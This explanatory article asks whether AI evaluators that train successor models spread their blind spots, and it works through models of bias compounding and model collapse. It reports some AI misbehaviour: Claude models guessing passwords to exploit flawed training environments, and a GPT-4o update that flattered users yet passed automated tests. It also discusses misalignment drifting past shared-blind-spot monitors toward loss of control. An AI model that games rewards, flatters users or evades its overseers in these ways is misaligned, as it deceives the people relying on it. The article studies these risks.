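# Do AI overseers that train their successors pass on their own blind spots?

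## How AI models take part in training their successors

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from examples of text and from judgements of its answers. People once supplied nearly all of both, but AI developers now hand much of that work to models they have already trained. These models may write sample answers, sort documents by quality or score the new model's output. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that developers have for years used one generation of models to help build the next.

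An evaluator, also called a judge, verifier or overseer, is a model that grades, ranks or filters material for training or testing another model. A successor is a later model trained using an earlier model's judgements or outputs. Each round of training is a generation, and the chain of models is a lineage. A successor often becomes the evaluator for the next model, so a fault in one evaluator could pass down the lineage and grow, hold steady or fade.

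### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection. The chip company NVIDIA pretrained the 550-billion-parameter model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens, which are words and word fragments. A pretrained model can continue a passage in almost any style, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

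The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers give the model prompts with good answers and it learns to imitate the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes updating ChatGPT this way, using ideal responses "written by humans or existing models".

Preference training works from comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form, developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The common Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores of answers A and B into the chance that a rater prefers A:

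P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and a response that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Once the reward model fits the raters' choices, developers use its scores in place of the raters' judgments and train the language model to earn high ones. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes both this method and direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a reward model.

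In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward signal rates them, and an algorithm makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The signal can come from a reward model, but in mathematics and programming it can often come from a simple program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. Developers call the second approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the opinion piece *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits it with many of the past year's gains in coding and mathematics.

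An earlier model can enter at any of these stages. It writes examples, filters them, or grades answers.

### Writing examples

Developers have a practical reason to let models write training text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model trained on a piece of knowledge in the same words as many as 100 times often could not answer questions about it, but could after the researchers rewrote the knowledge in varied forms. NVIDIA applied the idea to web pages in its Nemotron-CC collection. In NVIDIA's own comparison, models trained on the best part of that collection averaged 60.1 on ten tests, against 57.0 and 53.2 for models trained on two other web collections. The collections also differ in how their makers selected pages, so rewriting may not explain the whole gap.

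*Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes in unusual detail how many other models can contribute to training one. NVIDIA used Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write factual questions from Wikipedia articles, produce 5.4 million summaries of court cases and reason step by step through moral scenarios. When NVIDIA added the factual questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's pretraining, that model's score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from about 40 to 50.

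Other models also helped with fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3.2, from another Chinese company, wrote some of the exercises in using a computer's command line and then acted out the solutions. This produced about 370,000 conversations for the new model to imitate. Models from MiniMax, Zhipu and OpenAI supplied examples of web research, software repair and shorter reasoning. NVIDIA also trained more than ten specialist models of its own as teachers to correct the new model's answers token by token.

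A model can therefore descend from other companies' models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained on an NVIDIA dataset that DeepSeek and Qwen3 models had written. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset is bound by conditions from the DeepSeek and Qwen licences. Such a model could pick up a habit from Qwen3 even if its developers never ran Qwen3.

Other laboratories publish less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training sources but gives no amount. The ethics statement of *FineInstructions* (2026), a project that turns pretraining text into instructions and answers, warns that synthetic data may amplify the biases and errors of the model that wrote it, but gives no measurement of this effect.

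### Filtering examples

A filter selects the text a successor learns from without writing any of it. Web collections are too large for people to read, so developers rely on classifiers, models that sort documents into categories such as high and low quality. Filtered and synthetic web text together made up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining and about 38% in the second. Both figures include synthetic text, so the share that was only filtered is smaller.

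Developers also filter what other models have written. NVIDIA had a translation model turn 45,000 English examples of safe behaviour into six languages, then had each translation turned back into English and compared with the original. It dropped examples that scored below 0.8 for similarity, which removed 10 to 15% per language, and staff checked the highest and lowest scorers by hand. This method catches translations that garble the meaning, but it would miss a wrong word that happened to be translated back into the right one.

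Some filters target machine-made text. DeepSeek removed mass-produced and templated web pages from the training data of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) to lower the risk of model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-made data lose quality or variety.

A model's mistakes are harder to find when it filters its successor's training data than when it writes that data, because the good documents it wrongly removed are no longer there to inspect.

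### Grading answers

In early preference training, people rated the models' answers. *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced AI feedback, with a model replacing some of the human raters. First, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a short list of written principles and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, whose scores guided reinforcement learning. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but their role in harmlessness training was mainly to write the principles.

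Some AI graders now come from another company's line of models. The name of NVIDIA's reward model for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) begins with "Qwen3-Nemotron", which suggests that it was built on Alibaba's model. AI graders can still learn from human judgements. NVIDIA trained the reward model for the smaller *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on two collections of preference data, one of them drawn from people's votes in a public comparison of chatbots, and a synthetic set about safety. A grader trained this way passes on to the successor what it learned from human raters, along with any errors it made in learning from them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cautions that evaluators built on language models may also inherit those models' biases.

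Anthropic still uses crowd workers to choose between answers, but its models do much of the testing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored the new model's behaviour in about 2,900 simulated sessions. Two other Claude models summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos 5's training and rated how surprising or worrying each one was, and researchers then read a selection. By September, Mythos 5 had scored its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 4,100 sessions. These scores influence which problems the developers notice, and so what they repair before release or in the next generation, but don't directly change a model's parameters.

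These documents show that the practice is routine, but not how much of the training signal comes from models. OpenAI's account lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and users' approval among the things its reward signals measure, but does not give the shares that come from people, programs and models. Models also influence their successors by doing research. According to Fortune, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision. A model's mistake in an experiment or in training code could affect the next model even if no evaluator graded anything.

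### Blind spots, quirks and random errors

A blind spot is an error that an evaluator makes systematically and cannot detect by its own judgement. Anthropic encountered one while training Mythos 5.1. In part of the training, the model practised tasks by clicking and typing on simulated computers. Some tasks opened on a login page without providing a password, and the scoring favoured attempts that guessed one. Anthropic had tested the environments on older models, but those models were not capable enough to find certain loopholes, which therefore remained. When Anthropic later audited every computer-use environment, it found that about half rewarded cheating or made it possible, and it removed these from future training runs.

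Every released Claude model that Anthropic tested also guessed at passwords, so the habit did not begin with Mythos 5.1. The older models missed loopholes partly because of how they were run, since weaker models found more of them when given far more computing time and better instructions. Anthropic also admits to human error in not rechecking old environments after it improved its tests.

Only something outside an evaluator can reveal its blind spots. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o generally did well in the company's automated tests, even though it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the test results and positive signals from a small group of users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, and later wrote that the testers had picked up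 on a blind spot in its measurements.

A quirk is a systematic preference, harmful or not. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes an example from a test in which four models chose between two continuations of a passage. The models tended to prefer the continuation that felt more complete over the one that fitted the passage better. The weakest, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, chose correctly 45 to 56% of the time, depending on the type of text, where guessing would give 50%. A 70-billion-parameter version chose correctly 66 to 85% of the time. Further training helped correct the preference. Other quirks reduce accuracy only slightly and are mostly odd, like the fondness for goblins that turned up in OpenAI's models.

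A grader that gives an essay seven points on one reading and eight on the next is unreliable, but over thousands of essays these random errors largely cancel, so a successor learns little from them. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, built a test that separates random error from faults that models share. If two models each fail 10% of a set of equally easy questions and their errors are independent, they should both fail on about 1%. A joint failure rate of 5% would suggest a common cause. Their index measures this excess after allowing for the difficulty of each question. It gives easy questions more weight, because two capable models are unlikely to miss the same easy one independently. A second measure detects when both models choose the same wrong option more often than its general appeal would explain.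 Across 18 models from six families, they found statistically significant dependence of this kind. Such dependence matters when models help train their successors, because a second evaluator with the same blind spot will confirm the first one's mistake.

### What "compound" can mean

People who worry that errors compound may have quite different things in mind, and a simple equation helps to keep them apart. Let b(t) be the size of one bias in generation t, for instance the extra points that a model gives to long answers. Then

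b(t+1) = a·b(t) + c

Here a is the share of the bias that passes to the next generation, and c is the new bias that each round of training adds. The figures below illustrate a hypothetical lineage that starts from b = 0, with c = 1.

| Share passed on (a) | Bias after 3 generations | Bias after 10 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.5 | levels off at 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | rises by 1 each generation |
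| 1.2 | 3.6 | 26 | rises faster each generation |

Only the last row describes compounding, where a larger bias grows faster. This is amplification, meaning that a successor has more of the trait than faithful copying would give it. With a = 1, the bias grows by the same amount each generation. With a below 1, it approaches a ceiling of c/(1 − a), which can still be high. At a = 0.8, the ceiling is five times the bias that a single generation adds, and at a = 0.5 it is twice that bias.

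The column for three generations shows all three biases rising and still close together, so growth over a few generations does not prove that a exceeds 1. Comparing successive increases is more informative, because if a and c stay constant, each increase is a times the previous one. Experimenters could also plant a bias in the first model and keep new bias out, so that c = 0. After ten generations, about 11% of the planted bias would remain if a = 0.8, but it would have grown about sixfold if a = 1.2.

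Random errors add up to less bias in the same equation. Suppose c has a typical size of 1 but is equally likely to be positive or negative in each generation. With a = 1, the bias after ten generations would typically be about 3 in either direction, compared with 10 if c were always 1.

The equation simplifies real training. The value of a may differ between a blind spot and a quirk, or between a model that writes examples and one that only grades them, and it may change as models improve. Still, people who expect errors to compound and people who expect them to stay bounded could both accept the equation. They disagree about how large a is when laboratories train real models, and about what lowers it.

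## The case that evaluators' errors grow from one generation to the next

People who expect errors to compound think that a biased evaluator can make its successor more biased than it was. In the equation above, a would then be greater than 1. Quintin Pope, in *Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs*, describes how this could happen. Suppose a model with a slight bias against some group is asked to remove "factually implausible" passages from its successor's training text. It rates favourable passages about the group as a little less plausible than hostile ones, so it removes more of the favourable ones. The successor learns from text that is more hostile to the group, becomes more biased, and removes even more of the favourable passages when it prepares text for the next model. Pope thinks any mild preference could grow this way, including political attitudes and writing styles.

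Anthropic has the same worry about its own models. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that today's rare cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. They also describe a hopeful alternative, in which well-aligned models discover better safety methods than people have found. They think nobody may have the tools to tell which of the two is happening.

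Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) are more certain, writing in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that biases "compound across generations". In the loop they describe, people adopt a model's biases and then make decisions that can end up in the data that train later models. In hiring experiments, participants who worked with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences almost exactly. Their evidence for growth is that many biases are stronger in newer models. But newer models also differ in size and training methods, so this trend doesn't show that the older models' judgements caused the increase.

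The full argument makes four claims:

- Evaluators have systematic tastes as well as random errors.
- Choosing training material by those tastes makes the favoured traits more common in the next model.
- The next model then judges by its own, shifted taste.
- The model that tests the result shares the error, and so approves it.

The argument also assumes that little or no corrective data enters from outside the lineage. Evaluators' preferences, including one for their own writing, are well documented, so the dispute is mostly about the argument's other assumptions.

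### How selection changes the next model

An evaluator can only reward a trait that the model in training sometimes shows. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when one round of preference training makes a trait more common. They were studying sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the result applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Each answer gets a weight of e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Then

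change in the trait's share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the trait's share of answers before training, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without the trait, and Z is the average weight of all answers. The share grows if m₁ is larger than m₀ and shrinks if m₁ is smaller. For example, if 10% of answers have the trait, m₁ is 1.5 and m₀ is 1, the share rises to about 14%.

The formula also shows that a preference has little effect in one round if the model almost never agrees with false beliefs, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Training harder can reverse the change, because a few answers with extreme rewards then dominate the averages. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured one kind of answer, and that this bias predicted which way behaviour would change. The bias in their analysis comes from human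 raters, but the formula depends only on the rewards, so it would also apply to an AI evaluator.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, had already studied what happens when such rounds repeat. In their mathematical model, a generator produces several candidates, a user picks one by an extended version of the Bradley–Terry formula, and the next generator trains only on the picks. If the user chooses from very many candidates, each round multiplies the probability of every output by e^r, where r is the output's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If one output's reward is 0.4 points above the others', its odds therefore grow by a factor of about 1.5 every round.

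A style found in 10% of outputs has odds of 1 to 9. If those odds grow by a factor of 1.5 per round, they reach 7.6 to 9 after five rounds, so the style appears in 46% of outputs. After ten rounds they are about 58 to 9, or 86%. Choosing between only two candidates would slow the growth to a factor of about 1.2 per round.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward in this process keeps rising until only the highest-scoring kinds of output remain. They also showed that, with very many candidates, t rounds have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of strength 1/t for departing from the original model. Developers use that penalty to keep a model from drifting too far as training raises its reward. In a chain, the tenth model can therefore end up far from the first even if each model stays close to its predecessor.

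If b is the logarithm of the style's odds, each round adds the same amount, about 0.41, so a is exactly 1 and this is not yet compounding in the sense of the earlier equation. An evaluator whose preferences never change can still spread its favourite style through a whole lineage, but by steady accumulation.

### What happens when the taste changes too

The value of a can exceed 1 only if the evaluator's preference gets stronger as the style spreads. Suppose each round multiplies the style's odds by 1 plus five times its current share. The multiplier starts at 1.5, as before, but now grows with the style's share.

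| Round | Style's share with a fixed taste | Style's share with a growing taste |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% |
| 3 | 27% | 38% |
| 4 | 36% | 63% |
| 5 | 46% | 88% |

As in the earlier table, the first rounds barely tell the two cases apart.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analysed a loop of this kind, in which users' preferences move a little after each round towards whatever the model now tends to produce. They proved that, without outside data, almost any output can take over completely if it starts far enough ahead in both the model and the users' preferences.

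They tested this on an image generator that made pictures of ten kinds of object and animal in roughly equal numbers. The simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes. In each of 20 rounds, the model produced 10,000 images, the simulated users selected 5,000, and the researchers trained the model further on those. The share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead.

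This work is about human users whose tastes change, so it applies to AI evaluators only by analogy. The experiment also provides little evidence of how much the change in taste matters, because the simulated users cared only about aeroplanes from the start. When Wei and colleagues varied how quickly preferences changed, one kind of image still took over, so the users' strong initial taste was apparently enough to cause this. Testing whether a model that has absorbed a quirk also rewards it more strongly as an evaluator would require experiments on chains of models.

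### Two evaluators with different tastes

More than one party usually selects the data in a real lineage. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, modelled two. A model's owner chooses which outputs to train on, and the public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share and keep, which adds them to the pool of future training data. The long-run result depends on how far their favourites overlap:

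- If both have the same favourites, the model ends up producing only those.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives.
- If they have no favourites in common, the owner's favourites survive and the public can only choose among them.

Falahati and colleagues also proved that when the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this type can simultaneously preserve some of what each side alone prefers, give both sides equal influence, and produce a result that does not depend on the starting model.

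In this model, adding a second evaluator with the same taste only speeds up the loss of variety. A second evaluator with different tastes can remove the first one's quirks, but when their tastes overlap, it also removes good material that only one of them values. The proofs assume that tastes never change and that each model learns the selected data perfectly. They also assume that the original data shrink to a negligible share of the total, which may not happen in a real lineage of models.

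### How a bias can spread without selection

A trait can spread even if nobody selects for it, because learners fill gaps in their evidence with what they already expect. Researchers who study the evolution of language call this process iterated learning. One learner infers a language from some examples, then produces new examples for the next learner.

Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish published the central mathematical result, about Bayesian learners, in 2007. These learners start with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before they see any evidence, and update it by the rules of probability. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) restates the result that if the learners share a prior and each learns only from the one before, the chain converges to that prior wherever it starts.

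Suppose the learners give hypothesis A a prior probability of 0.7 and hypothesis B 0.3. Each learner sees one observation from its predecessor, which points to the predecessor's hypothesis 80% of the time. If the observation points to B, the probability of A becomes

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

If the observation points to A, the same calculation gives 0.90. The learner then adopts A or B at random with these probabilities and produces an observation for the next learner. In a chain that begins with B, the first learner adopts A with probability 0.8 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.48. The probability rises to 0.63 for the second learner and eventually settles at 0.70. In a chain that begins with A, it falls to 0.80, then 0.73, and settles at the same level.

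In its basic form, this result describes a bias that levels off, although people sometimes cite it as support for compounding. Each probability is about 0.32 times the previous one plus 0.48, so a is only 0.32, and the chain never becomes more biased than the learners were at the start. The result still implies that correcting the data once won't fix a shared blind spot, because the correction fades within a few generations.

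Other learning rules can amplify a bias. Suppose that learners initially give A a 70% chance of being true and B a 30% chance, that each sees one observation that is right 60% of the time, and that they always adopt the more probable hypothesis. Even after an observation that points to B, A remains ahead by 0.28 (0.7 × 0.4) to 0.18 (0.3 × 0.6). Every learner therefore chooses A, although each initially gave it only a 70% chance.

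A slight bias in each learner can also have a large effect over generations of neural networks. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which 300 generations of ten small networks passed on the meanings of quantifiers, words such as "some" and "most". The networks learned monotone quantifiers slightly more easily than others. "Some" is monotone because if some dogs are barking loudly, then some dogs are barking; "an even number of" is not. The chains began with random meanings and arrived at monotone ones.

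Chazelle and Wang (2016) proved in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that a slight, steady increase in the data each generation receives can stop the slide towards the prior.

Zhu and Griffiths ran similar chains with OpenAI's GPT-4. They gave it the results of ten coin flips and asked how often the coin would come up heads in future. They then used its answer to simulate ten new flips, and repeated the process for 12 rounds. The chains started with a 30, 50 or 70% chance of heads, but most ended close to 0 or 100%, much as in experiments with people, as the model's prior expectations replaced the starting data. GPT-4 was not retrained between rounds, however, so these chains show its prior expectations but not how retraining would change them.

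### A test with retrained language models

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested iterated learning with retraining, using two language models with 7 billion parameters each, Mistral and Meta's LLaMA-2. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. They ran every condition five times.

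Rare features of the language disappeared first. With LLaMA-2 and no filtering, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32% of its original diversity after ten generations, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Irregular English verb forms became 43% less frequent. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, although "went" mostly survived.

The share of verb forms that were regular rose from 0.62 to 0.87. It rose by 0.02 to 0.03 in each generation, so this bias accumulated steadily and did not compound.

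Another measure, used by Guo and colleagues, is how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When they started from artificially regular text, it went from 0.52 to 0.33. The two starting points led to nearly the same score, which fits the theory that chains drift towards a shared prior. The rise and fall is harder to reconcile with the idea that every bias grows with each generation.

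The researchers also tried filtering the passages. Keeping a random 70% made almost no difference, with a final score of 0.33. In another condition, a larger LLaMA-2 model graded the passages on consistency, whether a reader could answer questions from them, and whether they could be summarised faithfully. Training on the best 70% by these grades kept the score at 0.48 and cut the loss of irregular verb forms from 43% to 15%. A check with an evaluator from a different model family supported the finding.

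Here an AI evaluator slowed the drift, although the compounding argument might suggest the opposite. But the same evaluator, which was not one of the successive models, graded all ten generations, so the experiment does not test whether evaluators' preferences change when successors take over the grading. Each generation also started from the original model, so changes could not build up in the parameters.

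### When the tester shares the error

Even a bias that does not grow can do lasting harm if nobody detects it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this problem in plans to automate safety research. Under such a plan, copies of one AI agent work with people to gather evidence that the next agent is safe. If the evidence is good enough, the developers deploy the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

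Bowkis and colleagues argue that using AI systems to evaluate their successors could fail even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, because agents with the same parameters, training data or reward model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten experiments find no sign of danger in a new model, and each would miss a real danger half the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in a thousand. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, and would all miss the danger if that assumption were wrong. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten would miss the danger is about one in ten.

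Human review may not stop these errors from growing. Training agents to win human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they overlook. If agents begin to design safety measures, a flaw in one measure will affect all the later research that relies on it. Further experiments eventually expose such mistakes in physics, but AI developers might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the flaw.

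In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore how repeated correction could favour hidden faults. They simulated a population of 10,000 agents that became misaligned at different rates. After each step, the simulation removed the detectably misaligned agents and replaced them with aligned ones, whose traits it copied from the current population. Undetectable misalignment built up, but at a slowing rate, because the removals also weeded out the agents that drifted fastest. In the earlier equation, correction lowers *a* only for errors that a test can detect.

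Clymer and colleagues think their drift hypothesis is probably false for current language models. They point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mostly reasoned in benign ways, even though its developers did not train it to be honest or harmless. A commenter on *Will AI systems drift into misalignment* adds that when fine-tuning breaks down, a model should fall back towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining, which need not include any new harmful goal. That would resemble the return to a prior in iterated learning.

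Anthropic has responded to Bowkis and colleagues with a narrower form of automation. Its researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers that try to reduce one known fault at a time, such as deception. An objective benchmark tests whether each fix works, so the result does not depend on a person's flawed judgement. This stops shared errors from passing between generations, but only for faults that the benchmark measures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges that some faults have no benchmark, because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to test. Those faults are the most likely to become blind spots, and they could become dangerous in a more capable successor.

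### Whether anything enters from outside

*Value drift threat models* extends the compounding argument to a long line of successors, where only traits that survive every step remain. Power-seeking might survive because it is useful in almost any environment, while care for people might not, since nothing outside a sufficiently powerful AI would reliably maintain it. This conclusion depends heavily on there being no outside correction.

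The earlier example shows how much that assumption matters. If the evaluator's preference stays fixed and no outside data is added, the favoured style eventually takes over completely. If half of each generation's training data comes from outside and contains the style at its original rate of 10%, the style levels off at 16%. If only a tenth of the data comes from outside, it levels off at 74%.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that mixing in real data at every round keeps the model within a fixed distance of the original distribution, although its average reward still ends up higher than at the start. When Wei and colleagues used 90% real images in each round, all ten kinds of image kept nearly equal shares for 20 rounds, whichever kind the users preferred at first. When half the images were real, four kinds that they tracked fell from about 10% each to between 6 and 8%.

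Wei and colleagues also proved that enough real data leads every chain to the same stable result. But because the proof allows for the worst case, at the settings of their main experiment it would guarantee stability only if model-made data were less than about one part in ten billion. Support for more realistic mixtures therefore comes from their experiments, most of which they ran only once per setting.

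Outside data also help less if earlier models wrote or filtered them. In the example, if the style already made up 20% of the supposedly fresh half, its share would level off at 29% instead of 16%.

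## The case that outside data and outside checks keep errors bounded

The argument for compounding is strongest for models that learn mainly from their predecessors, and people who expect errors to stay bounded reply that laboratories don't train models that way. Developers keep the human text they already have and collect more. They usually start each new model from fresh parameters, so an old model's errors can reach it only through the training data. They also filter that data before reusing it. If these practices keep a below 1 in the earlier equation, bias may rise at first, but then it levels off.

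Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that pretraining does work roughly like this. Meta's training collections grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and nobody deletes the old text when a new model appears. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading model, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, whose training had started from its predecessor's parameters. They also expect the human-written share of the available text to keep falling, and are unsure whether it will approach zero. Their analysis covers only pretraining, whereas AI evaluators do much of their grading in later stages of training.

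### Model collapse

The dispute began with experiments that had no evaluator. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset and had it generate one for its successor. They ran the whole chain five times.

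The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. Later generations, which saw no original text, did worse on real articles, although they still learned part of the task. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, performance fell only slightly. Those models also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original text.

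Rare cases disappear first, as in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 uses an unusual construction, and a model writes 1,000 sentences for its successor. Even if the model has learned the frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of its sentences contains the construction. If none does, a successor that learns only from those sentences cannot recover the construction.

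Shumailov and colleagues proved that in the simplest version of this process, where each model copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, every feature eventually either vanishes or reaches a 100% share. A feature that starts with a 10% share has a 90% chance of vanishing. In Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs*, Leqi Liu of the University of Texas at Austin gives the example of a model that still describes furry cats well but no longer covers hairless ones. Shumailov told the magazine that large companies watch their data closely enough to catch such problems early, and that people building smaller models are at greater risk.

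### Keeping the old data beside the new

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers add model-written data to the old data instead of replacing the old data. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained the next model from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. Error on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated it.

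Accumulating data also makes the training set larger, so the researchers also tested replacing the old stories with an equally large set of new ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original stories mattered as well as the amount of text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a lineage's first data, even when models wrote it.

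Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the effect mathematically for linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs. Each generation adds random noise. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Models trained so far | New data replace old | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| In the long run | grows without limit | levels off at 1.64 |

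The limit of 1.64 is π²/6, the sum of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … The tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data, so its noise moves the estimate a tenth as far as the first batch's did and adds a hundredth as much squared error.

This proof covers random noise, but an evaluator's systematic bias adds up faster. Suppose each batch of model-written data contains a new bias of 1 unit. The first such batch makes up half the data and moves the estimate by half a unit, the next moves it by a third, and so on. After ten batches the bias is about 2, compared with 10 if each batch had replaced the last. After 100 batches it is about 4. Keeping the old data greatly slows the growth of this kind of error but doesn't stop it.

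Accumulation also failed to preserve some details in an experiment with pictures of faces. Later models still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on the accumulated mixture does worse than one trained only on real data.

### The dispute over what "collapse" means

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Under three of them, a model collapses if its error on real data rises at all, rises catastrophically or grows without limit. Four others concern what the model produces, which may lose variety, lose rare cases, blur distinct kinds of example together or include examples unlike any real ones. Under the last, a model collapses when adding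 data no longer helps as much as it should.

In one experiment on generating faces, whether the model collapsed depended on the definition of collapse. The error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because they used the term for error that grows without limit.

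Even the original model collapse experiment, by Shumailov and colleagues, looks milder under some definitions of collapse. In an earlier version of that work, perplexity rose, then fell back and settled at 12.5 to 50% above the first model's level. In late 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* still found no generally accepted definition of model collapse.

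Schaeffer and colleagues also asked how long total collapse would take. In the simplest mathematical model, the expected number of generations grows with the amount and variety of the data. For a collection the size of the public web, they calculated that people could train trillions of models before noticing collapse. They forecast that leading models will avoid runaway error but lose some rare cases, though they don't know how many or how quickly. An average score can hide this loss because rare cases contribute little to it.

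### Fresh data that models have already shaped

New human data keeps arriving in practice, mixed with text from earlier models that developers cannot reliably remove. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analysed this situation. In each round, the developer adds a batch of real data and a batch written by the latest model, then trains on everything collected so far. They proved that after t rounds the error is at most a constant times

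t^−min(p, α)

where α is the real share of each new batch and p describes how fast the model would learn from clean data. (When the two are equal, the bound is slightly weaker.) With p = 0.5, multiplying clean data by four halves the error. If 60% of each batch is real, contamination doesn't slow this rate, and 100 rounds cut the bound to a tenth. If only 10% is real, the bound falls by just 37% over the same 100 rounds. The model still approaches the truth, but very slowly.

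The result depends on the real data being representative. Wang and colleagues show that if the real data always have the same bias, the model converges to that bias instead, at the same speed. Correcting the real data over time lets later models recover. A biased evaluator that filters human text can have the opposite effect, as in Pope's example.

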